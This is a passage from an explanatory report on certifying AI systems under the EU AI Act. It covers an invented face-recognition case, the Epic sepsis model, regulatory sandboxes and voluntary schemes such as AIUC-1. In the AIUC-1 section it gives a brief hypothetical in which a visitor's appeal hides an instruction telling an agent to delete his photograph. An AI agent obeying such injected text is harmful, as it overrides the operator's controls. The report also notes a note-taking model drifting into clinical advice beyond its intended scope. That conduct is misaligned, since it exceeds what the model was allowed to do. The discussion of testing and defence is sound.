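A strict reading would make certificates more reliable, but it would also give Tarnwick a reason to delay improvements. If a new model halved the number of false alarms, visitors might have to wait months for it while the firm repeated its assessment. The AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

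Tarnwick can avoid some of these delays by using the exception for changes planned in advance. If it wants its software to learn each month from the alerts that guards confirm or reject, its technical documentation must describe what may change and how Tarnwick will keep the software compliant. For example, the software might install an update only if the updated version meets the original limits on misses and false alarms in a fresh test, and otherwise keep the current version.

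*Recital 128* adds that these changes must have been part of the original assessment, so writing "the software may improve over time" in the file would not be enough. The alarm firm must assess the learning process and its safeguards as well as the software's current performance. American regulators approve similar change-control plans for medical devices.

Customers can also trigger a new assessment. If the concert hall itself substantially modified the software, perhaps by retraining it on its own recordings, the hall would become the provider and would need its own conformity assessment. Under the Omnibus, Tarnwick would then have to help by handing over sufficient technical documentation, explaining known weaknesses and giving access for testing.

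The Omnibus applied most of the European Union's Annex VII to makers of regulated products, but not the paragraph on reporting changes and issuing supplements. These makers must follow their own product law on changes, though a substantial modification still requires a new assessment under the AI Act.

### When the provider assesses itself

The provider's own procedure, in Annex VI, is much shorter. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17 and that the technical documentation shows compliance with the Act's requirements. It also checks that its design process and its monitoring after sale match the documentation. AESIA advises assigning this last check to qualified staff who know the system, and says the provider must document the whole procedure and keep it available for the market surveillance authority.

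No outsider sees the data, tests the system or reviews the file before sale unless the provider asks one to. There is also no certificate that could expire.

Both procedures end the same way. The provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years, and adds the CE marking, which shows compliance with EU product rules. Software can carry the marking digitally. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the letters "CE", so buyers can tell whether an outside body was involved.

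### What the CE marking means for liability

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. It makes manufacturers pay for certain kinds of damage caused by defective products, even if they were not negligent. Jacobs and colleagues warn that the CE marking does not protect a company from such claims. They add that, in many cases, passing a conformity assessment does not justify concluding that a product meets all mandatory safety requirements.

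A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Tarnwick could use its certificate as evidence that it met the legal requirements, but a court could still find the software defective. The certificate might cover an earlier version, or the injury might involve a weakness the assessor never tested for.

If an injured person shows that the product violated a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court does not have to presume that a certified product was free of defects. It can also order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the technical documentation and the notified body's list of nonconformities.

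Manufacturers have a defence if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements. This defence would probably not help a company that followed a harmonised standard, because such standards are voluntary.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. If guards injured a visitor after a false match, she might have a claim against Tarnwick if she could show that a software defect caused the injury. A visitor who was only humiliated in front of the queue would have to rely on other laws, because the Directive does not cover discrimination or a loss of privacy alone.

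## Why a system that passes its developer's tests can still fail certification

Tarnwick's engineers have good reason to think version 4.2 works, since it correctly identified volunteers in 1,920 of 2,000 walks. The alarm firm could accept that figure and still refuse a certificate. Developers test mainly to decide whether software is good enough to release, but a certification body needs evidence that the version on sale meets every legal requirement when used as the provider describes.

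### A different question

Tarnwick's 2,000 walks tested only face recognition, which is just part of what the AI Act requires. The assessor must also check that guards can override an alert, that the log shows who confirmed it, and that the training photographs suit the audience.

Someone has to turn each requirement into a test or a procedure. *MARLA* (2026), a proposal for organising what companies and authorities learn from applying the Act, says this takes legal, technical and sector expertise. But technical teams often design assessments from their understanding of the system, while legal teams review requirements from their reading of the law. Tarnwick's engineers might measure how quickly an alert reaches the guard, and its lawyer might write that guards oversee every decision, without either checking whether a guard has time to compare the two photographs.

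Vague laws make this harder. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review of research on regulatory compliance in software, in which 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge named abstract regulations as one.

Developers can also misjudge what their product is for. The UK's medicines and medical devices regulator, the MHRA, runs a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a health coach called Nu, which its maker, Numan, presents as a wellness tool. Experts at a workshop considered the effect of adding blood test data, long-term memory and advice tailored to a user's condition. Each feature could be low-risk alone, but the combination looked like a medical device to them. Testing each feature separately would not have revealed this. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock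 Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports that participants also thought a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was insufficient, because a product's legal status should depend on what it does.

### The version on sale

Engineers test a version, fix the faults they find and release the result, so their last full test may have been run on a different version from the one they release.

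Versions are especially hard to identify when a product uses a language model. *Governance-as-Code* (2026), a study of applying the Act to generative AI, lists several changes that alter behaviour without replacing the underlying model, such as rewriting the standing instructions, rebuilding the index of documents that the system searches, or training a small add-on. None of these clearly counts as a substantial modification. A developer that records only the model's name cannot show which system it tested.

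It can also be unclear whether an improved version needs reassessment. Panakeia, an AI Airlock participant, makes software that examines tissue slides for cancer. It compared version 1.0 with version 1.1, which used better-checked data and an optimised model. The new version performed better and had the same intended purpose and risk class. Panakeia concluded that existing UK rules could in principle handle such an update, but they do not clearly define when an improvement becomes a significant change. The MHRA sees a risk that manufacturers may apply for a full reassessment of a small update, or release an important one with too little scrutiny.

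### Pass marks and used test data

An assessor wants a record that the pass mark was set before the test, but in ordinary development engineers often see a result first and then decide whether it is good enough. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes a trial in Austria that shows how much discretion this leaves. Researchers assessed emotion recognition software built for an interactive art film, using a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and covering only reliability and fairness. After they rebuilt the software, it scored 68.2% against a minimum of 60%, and they judged a gap of 7.85 percentage points between racial groups acceptable.

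However, accuracy was only 45.6% for people aged 70 and over, more than 22 points below the other age groups. The researchers listed this as a known limitation but still passed the software on fairness. They had found no more training data for that group, and older people were not the film's main audience. That may be reasonable for an art installation, and they said other uses would require a fix before certification. An outside assessor would still ask how large a gap they would have rejected, and whether they had written down that limit beforehand.

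Test data also loses its value with use. Suppose Tarnwick's engineers run the same 100 volunteers through every new version. By the tenth run they know that one man's beard causes most of the software's failures to recognise him, and they adjust the software until it does. The score rises, but the software may be no better with other bearded men. The MHRA's report says that data for regulatory benchmarking must be independent of the manufacturer's development process.

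### Records and the origin of data

An assessor should be able to start from a requirement and follow the records to the evidence. For Tarnwick, the trail might start with the duty to manage foreseeable misuse. The risk analysis lists blurred watch-list photographs, the design includes a check that rejects them, and a test report shows that version 4.2 rejected 198 of 200. Buscemi and colleagues include such traceability in their checks on technical documentation. Developers often have the same information, but it is scattered across bug reports, chat messages and the memories of former engineers.

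*AIReg-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for language models that assess compliance, illustrates what can go wrong. Its annotators reviewed technical documentation for fictional AI systems. They repeatedly found:

- *Risk management.* The provider left continuing monitoring to the user and neglected risks to vulnerable people.
- *Data.* The provider knew about gaps or biases but gave a weak reason for leaving them.
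- *Logging.* The system did not record its intermediate steps.
- *Human oversight.* The design had no stop button or clear information about risks.
- *Robustness and security.* The provider described no continuing checks and no fallback if the system failed.

Because the systems are invented, the list does not show how common these faults are in real applications.

The origin of data is the hardest thing to document late in a project. Tarnwick needs to know who took each training photograph, on what terms, and what kinds of people the collection contains. The Austrian researchers began with 20,940 facial images that had no information on race, gender or age, so they could not assess fairness. They later used other software to estimate these characteristics and found the collection heavily skewed towards white people. Estimated labels are better than none, but if the labelling software makes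 more mistakes with one group, the fairness results for that group will be unreliable.

### The company and the independence of its evidence

Test scores are weak evidence of how a company will react when its system's performance changes. NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, which drafts hospital discharge summaries, has a plan for this that an assessor can examine. Under the plan, the developers monitor measures such as how often the tool invents content, and may change the instructions or the underlying model only if the new version passes checks on the same measures. An auditor could pick a past update and see whether the developers followed this rule.

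Developers who test their own work also know where it is weak and may avoid testing those areas without meaning to. A later section covers the conflicts of interest that remain when a developer pays an outsider to do the testing.

A test may not be independent just because another AI system judges the results. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes how Philips Healthcare generated 4,000 artificial radiology reports with a language model and evaluated them using both people and automated methods. The MHRA warned that when one language model judges another, it may reinforce the same errors instead of catching them.

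### Components from a supplier

Many providers buy part of their system from a company that treats its training data and test results as trade secrets. Article 25 of the AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and access that the provider needs to comply. But a provider that has already built its product around a component is in a weak position to negotiate.

A provider's own tests of a bought component show how well it performs in the product, but not what data it was trained on. The component may also change, and AI Airlock participants reported that outside models can alter a product's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to any particular update.

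Responsibility can also be unclear. In ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments* (2025), the lawyer William Dunning gives the example of a business that uses ChatGPT to sort job applications. He says there is a lot of uncertainty about whether all the high-risk requirements would then apply, and to whom.

### Tarnwick's first application

The following case is invented. Tarnwick applies for a certificate for version 4.2, and the alarm firm's assessor records six nonconformities.

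| Finding | Evidence that would close it | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnwick tested build 4.2.0 but sells 4.2.3, which has a new component for finding faces in the picture | Results for the build on sale, with a digital fingerprint that identifies it | New tests |
| Tarnwick chose the match threshold using its test volunteers, and relaxed its false alarm limit from 0.05% to 0.1% after seeing the results | A reasoned limit and a fixed threshold, both dated before a test on new people | New documents and new tests |
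| The file does not show that the software rejects blurred watch-list photographs, although the engineers tested this | The existing test report, linked to the risk and to the version tested | New documents |
| Tarnwick has no record of where a third of its training photographs came from | The seller's records or, failing that, a model trained without those photographs | New documents or retraining |
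| The software missed 20 of 100 walks by the five volunteers over 65, an age group that is rare in the training data | Suitable training data and a test with many more older volunteers | Retraining and new tests |
| The supplier of the face-finding component refuses to share its documentation | The documentation, or a replacement component with adequate records | New documents, or a replacement and new tests |

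Tarnwick is most likely to dispute the finding about the false alarm limit. Its software flagged two of 8,000 strangers, or 0.025%, which is below both the original limit of 0.05% and the relaxed limit of 0.1%. But that result shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.08%, so the software passes at the relaxed limit and fails at the original one. Tarnwick may have had a good reason to relax the limit, but the assessor can see only that the change came after the results and turned a fail into a pass.

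The misses among older volunteers are a more serious problem. These volunteers took 5% of the walks but accounted for 25% of the misses. Five people are too few to measure the error rate for everyone over 65, but the result and the training data both suggest that the rate is higher for them than for younger people.

Tarnwick would waste money if it worked down the table from the top, because retraining will produce a new version and any test of 4.2.3 would then apply to old software. Tarnwick should first resolve the problems with the supplier's component and the undocumented photographs, then retrain, then fix the threshold and the limits, and only then recruit new volunteers. One large test could supply the evidence for several findings. The blurred photographs need an afternoon of paperwork, unless retraining or the new component affects that check.

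### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known gap between a developer's figures and an outside test comes from American hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic used data on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

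Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays, reported an area of 0.63. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model caught a third of the sepsis cases, and about one in eight alerts was correct.

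In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic had used a different definition of sepsis and was not wrong in its analysis. Epic relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not meaningful to patients or hospitals. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so an alert at that point may tell them little.

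Later studies mostly supported the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools. The sepsis model's pooled area under the curve was 0.65, with individual hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's tools for predicting readmission and death also did worse than the company had reported. But its tool for detecting general deterioration scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 Epic had reported.

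Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It adopted a clinical definition of sepsis and let each hospital adapt the model to its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems.

| Measure | Result across the four health systems |
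|---|---|
| Area under the curve, version 1 | 0.65 to 0.84 |
| Area under the curve, version 2 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Score at which version 2 caught 60% of cases | 14 to 37 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at that score | 13% to 26% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere and broadly matched or exceeded Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But when the researchers asked whether a high score predicted sepsis within the next four hours, the area under the curve fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and staff would have had to check 24 to 69 high scores to find one case. On Epic's advice, the study also left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

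The row of scores matters most when a hospital installs the system. A hospital that copied another's alert setting could miss far more patients than it expected, or give its staff more alerts than they can handle. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend local testing. Ninety-five healthcare organisations used the second version by August 2025, but more than 100 still used the first, four years after the Michigan study.

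### Evidence from sandboxes and trials

The AI Act's own assessments have no failure rate yet. The nearest evidence comes from sandboxes and trials, and all of it is small.

The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications for the second phase of the AI Airlock, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. All seven went through expert workshops, and three also had practical testing. One of the three, TORTUS, listens to medical consultations and uses a language model to draft the notes. Its maker had classed it as a low-risk device that only helps with documentation.

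The company tested two safeguards on simulated cases and then under real clinical conditions. The safeguard that removes invented content worked in both. The other, designed to stop people from manipulating the model through its input, greatly reduced out-of-scope output in simulation but made no significant difference in clinical use, because real users were not trying to manipulate the model.

TORTUS achieved a precision of 0.989 in real use. Precision normally means the share of a system's output that is correct. Yet about 39% of real notes contained possible out-of-scope content without active safeguards, such as material that went beyond documentation towards clinical advice, and 20% did with safeguards. A developer who looked only at precision would have seen a strong result, but an assessor would also have to ask why a fifth of the notes might not fit the intended purpose.

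MHRA's *Phase 2 Candidate Case Studies* (2026) explains that the companies did all the testing and analysis themselves, with the regulator advising on the approach, so these figures are not independent measurements.

The earlier pilot accepted five of 40 applicants, and four finished. One of them, AutoMedica, asked its system 436 medical questions. The system invented nothing when it drew its answers from official guidelines, while a baseline model invented content 23 times. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 436 questions is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.7%, and that limit applies only if doctors ask similar questions. Another participant, Newton's Tree, monitored the use of AI at two hospitals and found that staff at one relied on it too much, which tests of the software alone would have missed.

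Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026) describes a seven-month German simulation of an AI Act sandbox with two medical start-ups. No technical testing took place, because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use. Two companies are too few to show how common this problem is, but it is easy to overlook until testing is due to start.

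Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and the experience led to the compliance guides that AESIA published that December, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

The Austrian trial provides the most detailed account of a full cycle of failure, repair and reassessment. The original software chose among four emotions and was right about 54% of the time. Closer testing showed that its average confidence was only 27%, barely above the 25% it would have if it rated all four emotions equally likely. The researchers changed the design, added data and retrained the software, which raised accuracy to 68.2% and average confidence to 78.7%. They counted both as improvements, but confidence about ten points above accuracy suggests that the new software is overconfident, which a further test could have checked.

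### When the records and the performance disagree

A poor system can pass an assessment if its records are good. Epic could have compiled a complete and honest file showing that its first model predicted sepsis as defined by billing codes. An assessor who checked only whether the results supported that claim would have had no reason to object. To find the problem, the assessor would have had to ask a doctor whether billing codes were the right way to define sepsis, or test the model at another hospital.

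The Austrian researchers had a similar problem on a smaller scale. The catalogue they used relies mainly on documentation, and the documented accuracy of the original software had looked acceptable. They found the low confidence only when they tested the software themselves. This is a strong argument for notified bodies' power to run their own tests, and for using that power even when the documentation looks acceptable.

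A system can also fail an assessment without direct evidence that it performs poorly. When the original art-film software failed on fairness, the researchers lacked the data to tell whether it treated anyone unfairly. Tarnwick's missing link to the test of blurred photographs made nobody less safe. Of the assessor's six findings, only the one on older people was direct evidence of poor performance.

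A good system can even lose marks because the reference answers are wrong. Octopath, another AI Airlock product, detected 32% more dividing cells in tissue samples than pathologists did. A test that treated the pathologists as always right would count every extra detection as an error. Molecular staining suggested that a high proportion of these detections were correct.

Refusing a certificate because records are missing is still reasonable. The provider has to show that its system complies, and an assessor who assumed compliance without the records would be guessing. But customers and journalists should read the reasons for a refusal before they conclude that the product is dangerous.

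### What developers can do early

Preparing for certification is easiest before the developer collects any data. The developer can write down the intended purpose, work out which laws apply and check that it may lawfully use its test data. Working out which laws apply can be hard. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), an interview study, found that companies struggled more with overlapping EU laws than with the AI Act itself. For medical devices, Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of guidance for artificial intelligence in medical devices* (2026) introduces a roadmap of what the Act adds to the existing rules.

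Supplier contracts also belong at this stage. A company that has not yet chosen a component can make documentation and notice of changes a condition of buying it.

During development, engineers can record the source of each dataset when it arrives and the reason for each pass mark when they set it. The Austrian researchers found that answering the assessment questions as they built the system naturally produced documentation. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist that covers whether providers update their documentation whenever the system's architecture changes or they add an outside component. Tarnwick could enforce this by having its release tool block each new version until someone has updated the file.

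Someone outside the development team should keep a set of test data that the engineers never see. The engineers can use other data for daily work and have the sealed set used only to test a version they intend to sell. Each test reveals something about the sealed data, so the company needs a budget for replacing it.

Before applying for certification, the developer can run the system alongside normal work without letting it affect decisions. Tarnwick could do this for a month at a willing venue, if privacy law allows, with staff volunteers on the watch list and nobody acting on the alerts. It would learn how the software performs with real crowds and lighting, and whether the guards look at the screen.

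A regulatory sandbox can help with legal questions that a company cannot settle by asking a lawyer. Access is free for small companies, though taking part does not create a presumption of conformity. The German project recommends that companies apply while the product can still be changed, and that they bring plans, technical documentation and software that testers can run.

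## Voluntary certificates for AI management systems and products

Tarnwick has no notified body to apply to yet, but it can already buy voluntary certificates. Some cover how a company manages AI, and others cover a particular system. The concert hall's managers could easily take either kind as proof that the software on their door works.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its auditors

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for AI management systems, in December 2023. It covers how an organisation develops, uses and oversees AI, including transparency, bias, human oversight and risk, according to Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026). Tarnwick would have to write an AI policy, make someone responsible for it, and assess its own risks and its systems' effects on people and society. It would also have to compare its safeguards with a list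 in the standard and justify any it left out.

The outside audit has the same two stages as the audit of a quality management system. In the first stage, the auditor also checks which parts of the company the certificate will cover, since Tarnwick chooses its scope. In the second, the auditor might pick the impact assessment for version 4.2 and ask an engineer what changed because of it. The certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns every year for a smaller audit and must do a full one before renewing the certificate.

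The auditor checks that Tarnwick set a limit on false alarms, tested against it and acted on the result, but does not have to run the software. Tarnwick largely decides for itself whether 0.1% is a sensible limit for a concert hall, because the standard lets a company set its own objectives and decide how much risk to accept. A company with a mediocre product can get the certificate if it recognizes the problem and has a working plan to improve the product.

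This freedom also makes the standard a poor fit for the AI Act, because a provider can't lower the Act's requirements by accepting more risk. The Commission has cited EN 18286 and not ISO/IEC 42001, so the certificate gives no presumption of conformity. Tarnwick could still reuse much of the paperwork when a notified body audits its quality management system.

ISO/IEC 42006, a standard from July 2025, adds AI-specific requirements to those that apply to all management system auditors (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) justifies specific competence criteria for auditors because this certification market is new. The contents list published by ISO also includes conflicts of interest and a compulsory annex on audit time. The annex should make it harder for a certifier to win customers by promising a very short visit.

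The American accreditation body ANAB first accredited a firm to certify AI management systems in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. That was ten months before the ISO/IEC 42006 rules for certifiers appeared, so a buyer with an older certificate should check who issued it and whether that certifier was accredited. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025) reported that BSI, the British standards body, which also sells certification, had accreditation from both the British and Dutch accreditation bodies by November 2025.

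Small firms can also get the certificate. Dynascale, a technology group on the Isle of Man that sells AI and workforce management tools, received one in 2026 after an audit found no nonconformities. This result reflects well on the company's procedures but does not measure its software.

### TRUSTED AI and its statistical tests

TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, offers a certificate for the AI system itself. It began work on the scheme, called TRUSTED AI, in 2019 with machine-learning researchers in Linz, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025) explain the criteria in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*. Theirs is an insiders' account, because several of them work for TÜV AUSTRIA or for TRUSTIFAI, the company's joint venture for AI auditing.

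The criteria cover secure software development, the data and model, and ethics and data protection. According to *Solution*, TÜV AUSTRIA's web page on the scheme, assessors first examine documents and interview staff, then inspect the machine-learning components and their protection against manipulation. They return every year, and the certificate must be renewed after three years. The scheme is limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, so it would probably cover Tarnwick's face-matching model but not a general-purpose chatbot.

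Before any test, the provider has to define the "application domain". The definition describes the operating conditions and the technical requirements for the input, such as camera resolution. It must also explain how to draw a random sample of cases, so that an outsider can repeat the test. Tarnwick would have to specify how to choose the venues, evenings and visitors to film.

Schweighofer and colleagues use an example to show why the sampling method matters. A system finds scratches on painted metal parts, and 80% of the parts are blue and the rest are red. If the tester picks parts at random, a score of 80% could mean the system is right about every blue part and wrong about every red one. If the tester picks equal numbers of each colour, a score of 80% means it is right about at least 60% of the red ones. A buyer who knows only the score can't tell these cases apart.

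The provider then sets minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and the tester checks whether the system exceeds them by more than chance would explain. Suppose the requirement is 90% accuracy and the system gets 94 of 100 cases right. A system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least that well 11.7% of the time, which is above the 5% limit, so the tested system fails. If it got 188 of 200 cases right, also 94%, that probability would be 3.2% and it would pass.

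This test is slightly more lenient than the one Tarnwick set itself, so two certificates with the same pass mark can differ in strictness. A system exactly at the pass mark has about a 2.5% chance of passing Tarnwick's test and a 5% chance of passing this one. A result of 1,919 correct identifications in 2,000 walks narrowly fails Tarnwick's test but passes this one.

Most systems are tested against several pass marks. Schweighofer and colleagues apply the 5% limit to the whole set of tests, because the chance of passing at least one by luck grows with each test. If the limit applied separately to each of ten independent tests, a system exactly at every pass mark would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one. Applying the limit to the whole set is arguably stricter than necessary when a system must pass all ten, since passing one by luck would not earn it a certificate.

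The most useful part of their account may be the faults they found in real audits:

- The developer trained and tested a system on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but meant to sell it across Europe.
- Images from the same video were in both the training data and the test data.
- The developer imitated difficult operating conditions by applying filters to ordinary images, so neither training nor testing included the real conditions.
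- A few simple rules written by an expert could have done the job without machine learning.

Schweighofer and colleagues don't say how common each fault was. They report several audits of systems already in use, and TRUSTIFAI's press release *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026) mentions "numerous projects" (in German), but neither source names a certified product. The scheme is not accredited, and Schweighofer and colleagues say it does not replace a notified body's assessment under the AI Act.

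TRUSTIFAI, which is partly owned by TÜV AUSTRIA, also offers to help companies prepare for the certificate that TÜV AUSTRIA issues. Notified bodies are not allowed to give such advice, so the two businesses would need to be clearly separate if TÜV AUSTRIA wanted to become a notified body.

### Singapore's tests and testers

Singapore has focused on testing methods and the firms that use them. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released the AI Verify testing framework in 2022 to let companies assess their systems against 11 governance principles. IMDA extended the framework to generative AI in 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation, its non-profit subsidiary.

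In February 2025 the two organisations launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations already using generative AI (Damazo-Santos, 2025, *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses*). The testers examined the whole application instead of the underlying language model. More than 100 people from over 33 companies took part, and AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* links to 17 case studies. Fifteen of the applications summarised text, 13 drew on retrieved documents and ten held longer conversations, with many doing more than one of these (AI Verify Foundation, *Global AI Assurance Pilot*).

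The organisers found it difficult to narrow risks down to specific tests because the risks depended on the industry, use, culture and language, TechNode Global reported. They also concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. These findings suggest that it would be difficult to certify AI cheaply with a standard set of questions.

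A permanent "sandbox" followed the pilot, and by May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors. The cases listed by the AI Verify Foundation (2026) show how specific the tests have to be. A Thai banking group's internal chatbot had to handle Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in the Latin alphabet. A hospital's chatbot answered junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses, so its testers would need to be able to recognize a dangerous answer.

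Singapore has since begun to accredit firms that test AI systems. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the programme assesses a firm's technical skills, finances and capacity to do the work. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The foundation warns that it does not guarantee that any AI system is safe, and that an accredited firm's assessment does not cover later changes to the system. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) announced that Singapore has also proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, an international standard for testing generative AI.

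### AIUC-1 and insurance for AI agents

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as issuing refunds or editing code. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched it in 2025 and also sells insurance against agents' mistakes.

If Tarnwick built an agent that handled appeals from banned visitors and could remove people from the watch list, a visitor might hide an instruction in his appeal telling the agent to delete his photograph. ISO/IEC 42001 does not require an auditor to test for this, but AIUC-1 covers such attacks. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in areas including security, reliability and privacy.

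According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC accredited, AIUC helps the company fix gaps in its policies and technology, then tests the agent against simulated attacks and failures such as invented answers and leaked data. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to auditors and holds the certificate, says the tests involve thousands of scenarios and take place at least quarterly.

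The results affect the price and availability of AIUC's insurance (Insurance Journal, 2025). One of the founders compared this to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, became the first company with a policy based on the standard, according to AgentInsured (2026), an anonymous website on the subject.

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, is concerned that one company, AIUC, writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares AIUC to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave some of them inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents failed.

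Their reply is somewhat persuasive, but only for agents that AIUC insures and losses that its policies cover. If an agent wrongly kept an innocent visitor on a watch list and she never made a claim, the insurer would lose nothing. Claims records would be the best evidence of whether the incentive works, but the first policy is less than a year old.

Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. Vendors can meet some controls on safety and social harm with documents alone.

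The standard has spread despite this. The accounting firm KPMG has a certificate, as do the makers of the coding tool Cursor and the legal assistant Harvey. BSI also offers to certify agents (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). In October 2026 the American accountants' association, the AICPA, joined AIUC in what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The review combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, the AICPA's established report on a service company's controls (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). The AICPA has long experience of supervising auditors, but its involvement does not by itself separate AIUC's testing from AIUC's insurance business.

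### What a buyer gets from each scheme

| Scheme | Object | Tests of the AI | Assessor | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | The auditor need not run any | A certification body, preferably an accredited one | A certificate and its scope |
| TRUSTED AI | One system in a defined application domain | Statistical tests against pass marks, and inspection of the model | TÜV AUSTRIA | A certificate |
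| Singapore's pilot and sandbox | A generative AI application in use | Tests designed for that application | A specialist testing firm | A case study, but no certificate |
| Singapore's tester accreditation | A testing firm | None; the programme checks the firm's testing services | AI Verify Foundation | The firm's accreditation |
| AIUC-1 | An agent chosen by the vendor | Simulated attacks and failures, at least quarterly | AIUC runs the tests, and an auditor reviews the evidence | A certificate, and on request the latest test evidence |

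### Whether voluntary schemes help

The best argument for these schemes is that certifiers need to learn how to assess AI before the law requires it. Notified bodies will need people who can recognise when a test set overlaps with the training data, and TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have already encountered this fault. TRUSTIFAI says its experts also sit on the committees writing standards for the AI Act. In October 2026, BSI launched a scheme for high-risk biometrics (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). A certifier that has practised on software like Tarnwick's should be better prepared to assess such software under the Act.

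Voluntary schemes can also create demand for outside testing. Testing firms need this demand because they can't keep specialists on staff if they have no clients until December 2027. Singapore's government designed its pilot partly to expand the market for outside testing, according to MDDI's *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit*.

The argument against voluntary certificates is that buyers mistake management certificates for product certificates. Isle of Man Today wrote that Dynascale had achieved "a new international standard for artificial intelligence", and a reader could reasonably conclude that the company's AI had passed a test. This confusion benefits sellers, since a management certificate may be easier to get than a good test result and can look just as impressive in a brochure. Some evidence from other industries, examined in a later section,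 also suggests that weak firms are more eager to get certified.

The schemes are probably worth having because they give certifiers experience, whether or not buyers understand the certificates. For now, though, they do more to prepare certifiers than to protect buyers. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows an AIUC-1 audit covered. The concert hall should likewise ask Tarnwick which version the assessor tested, at what kind of entrance and on how many people.

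## Medical devices, where AI has been approved before sale for longest

Most schemes for assessing AI are too new to have results, but medical devices have a record that researchers can study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise most devices that pose any real risk before sale, and it publishes a list of those that use AI, the earliest of which dates from 1995. The FDA authorised ten in the first decade and 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*.

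The latest update of the FDA's list of AI devices, from 4 September 2026, has 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs, an AI vendor. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete because the agency finds devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. About three quarters of the listed devices are for radiology, and many of these check one kind of scan for a few specific abnormalities.

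### The FDA's three routes

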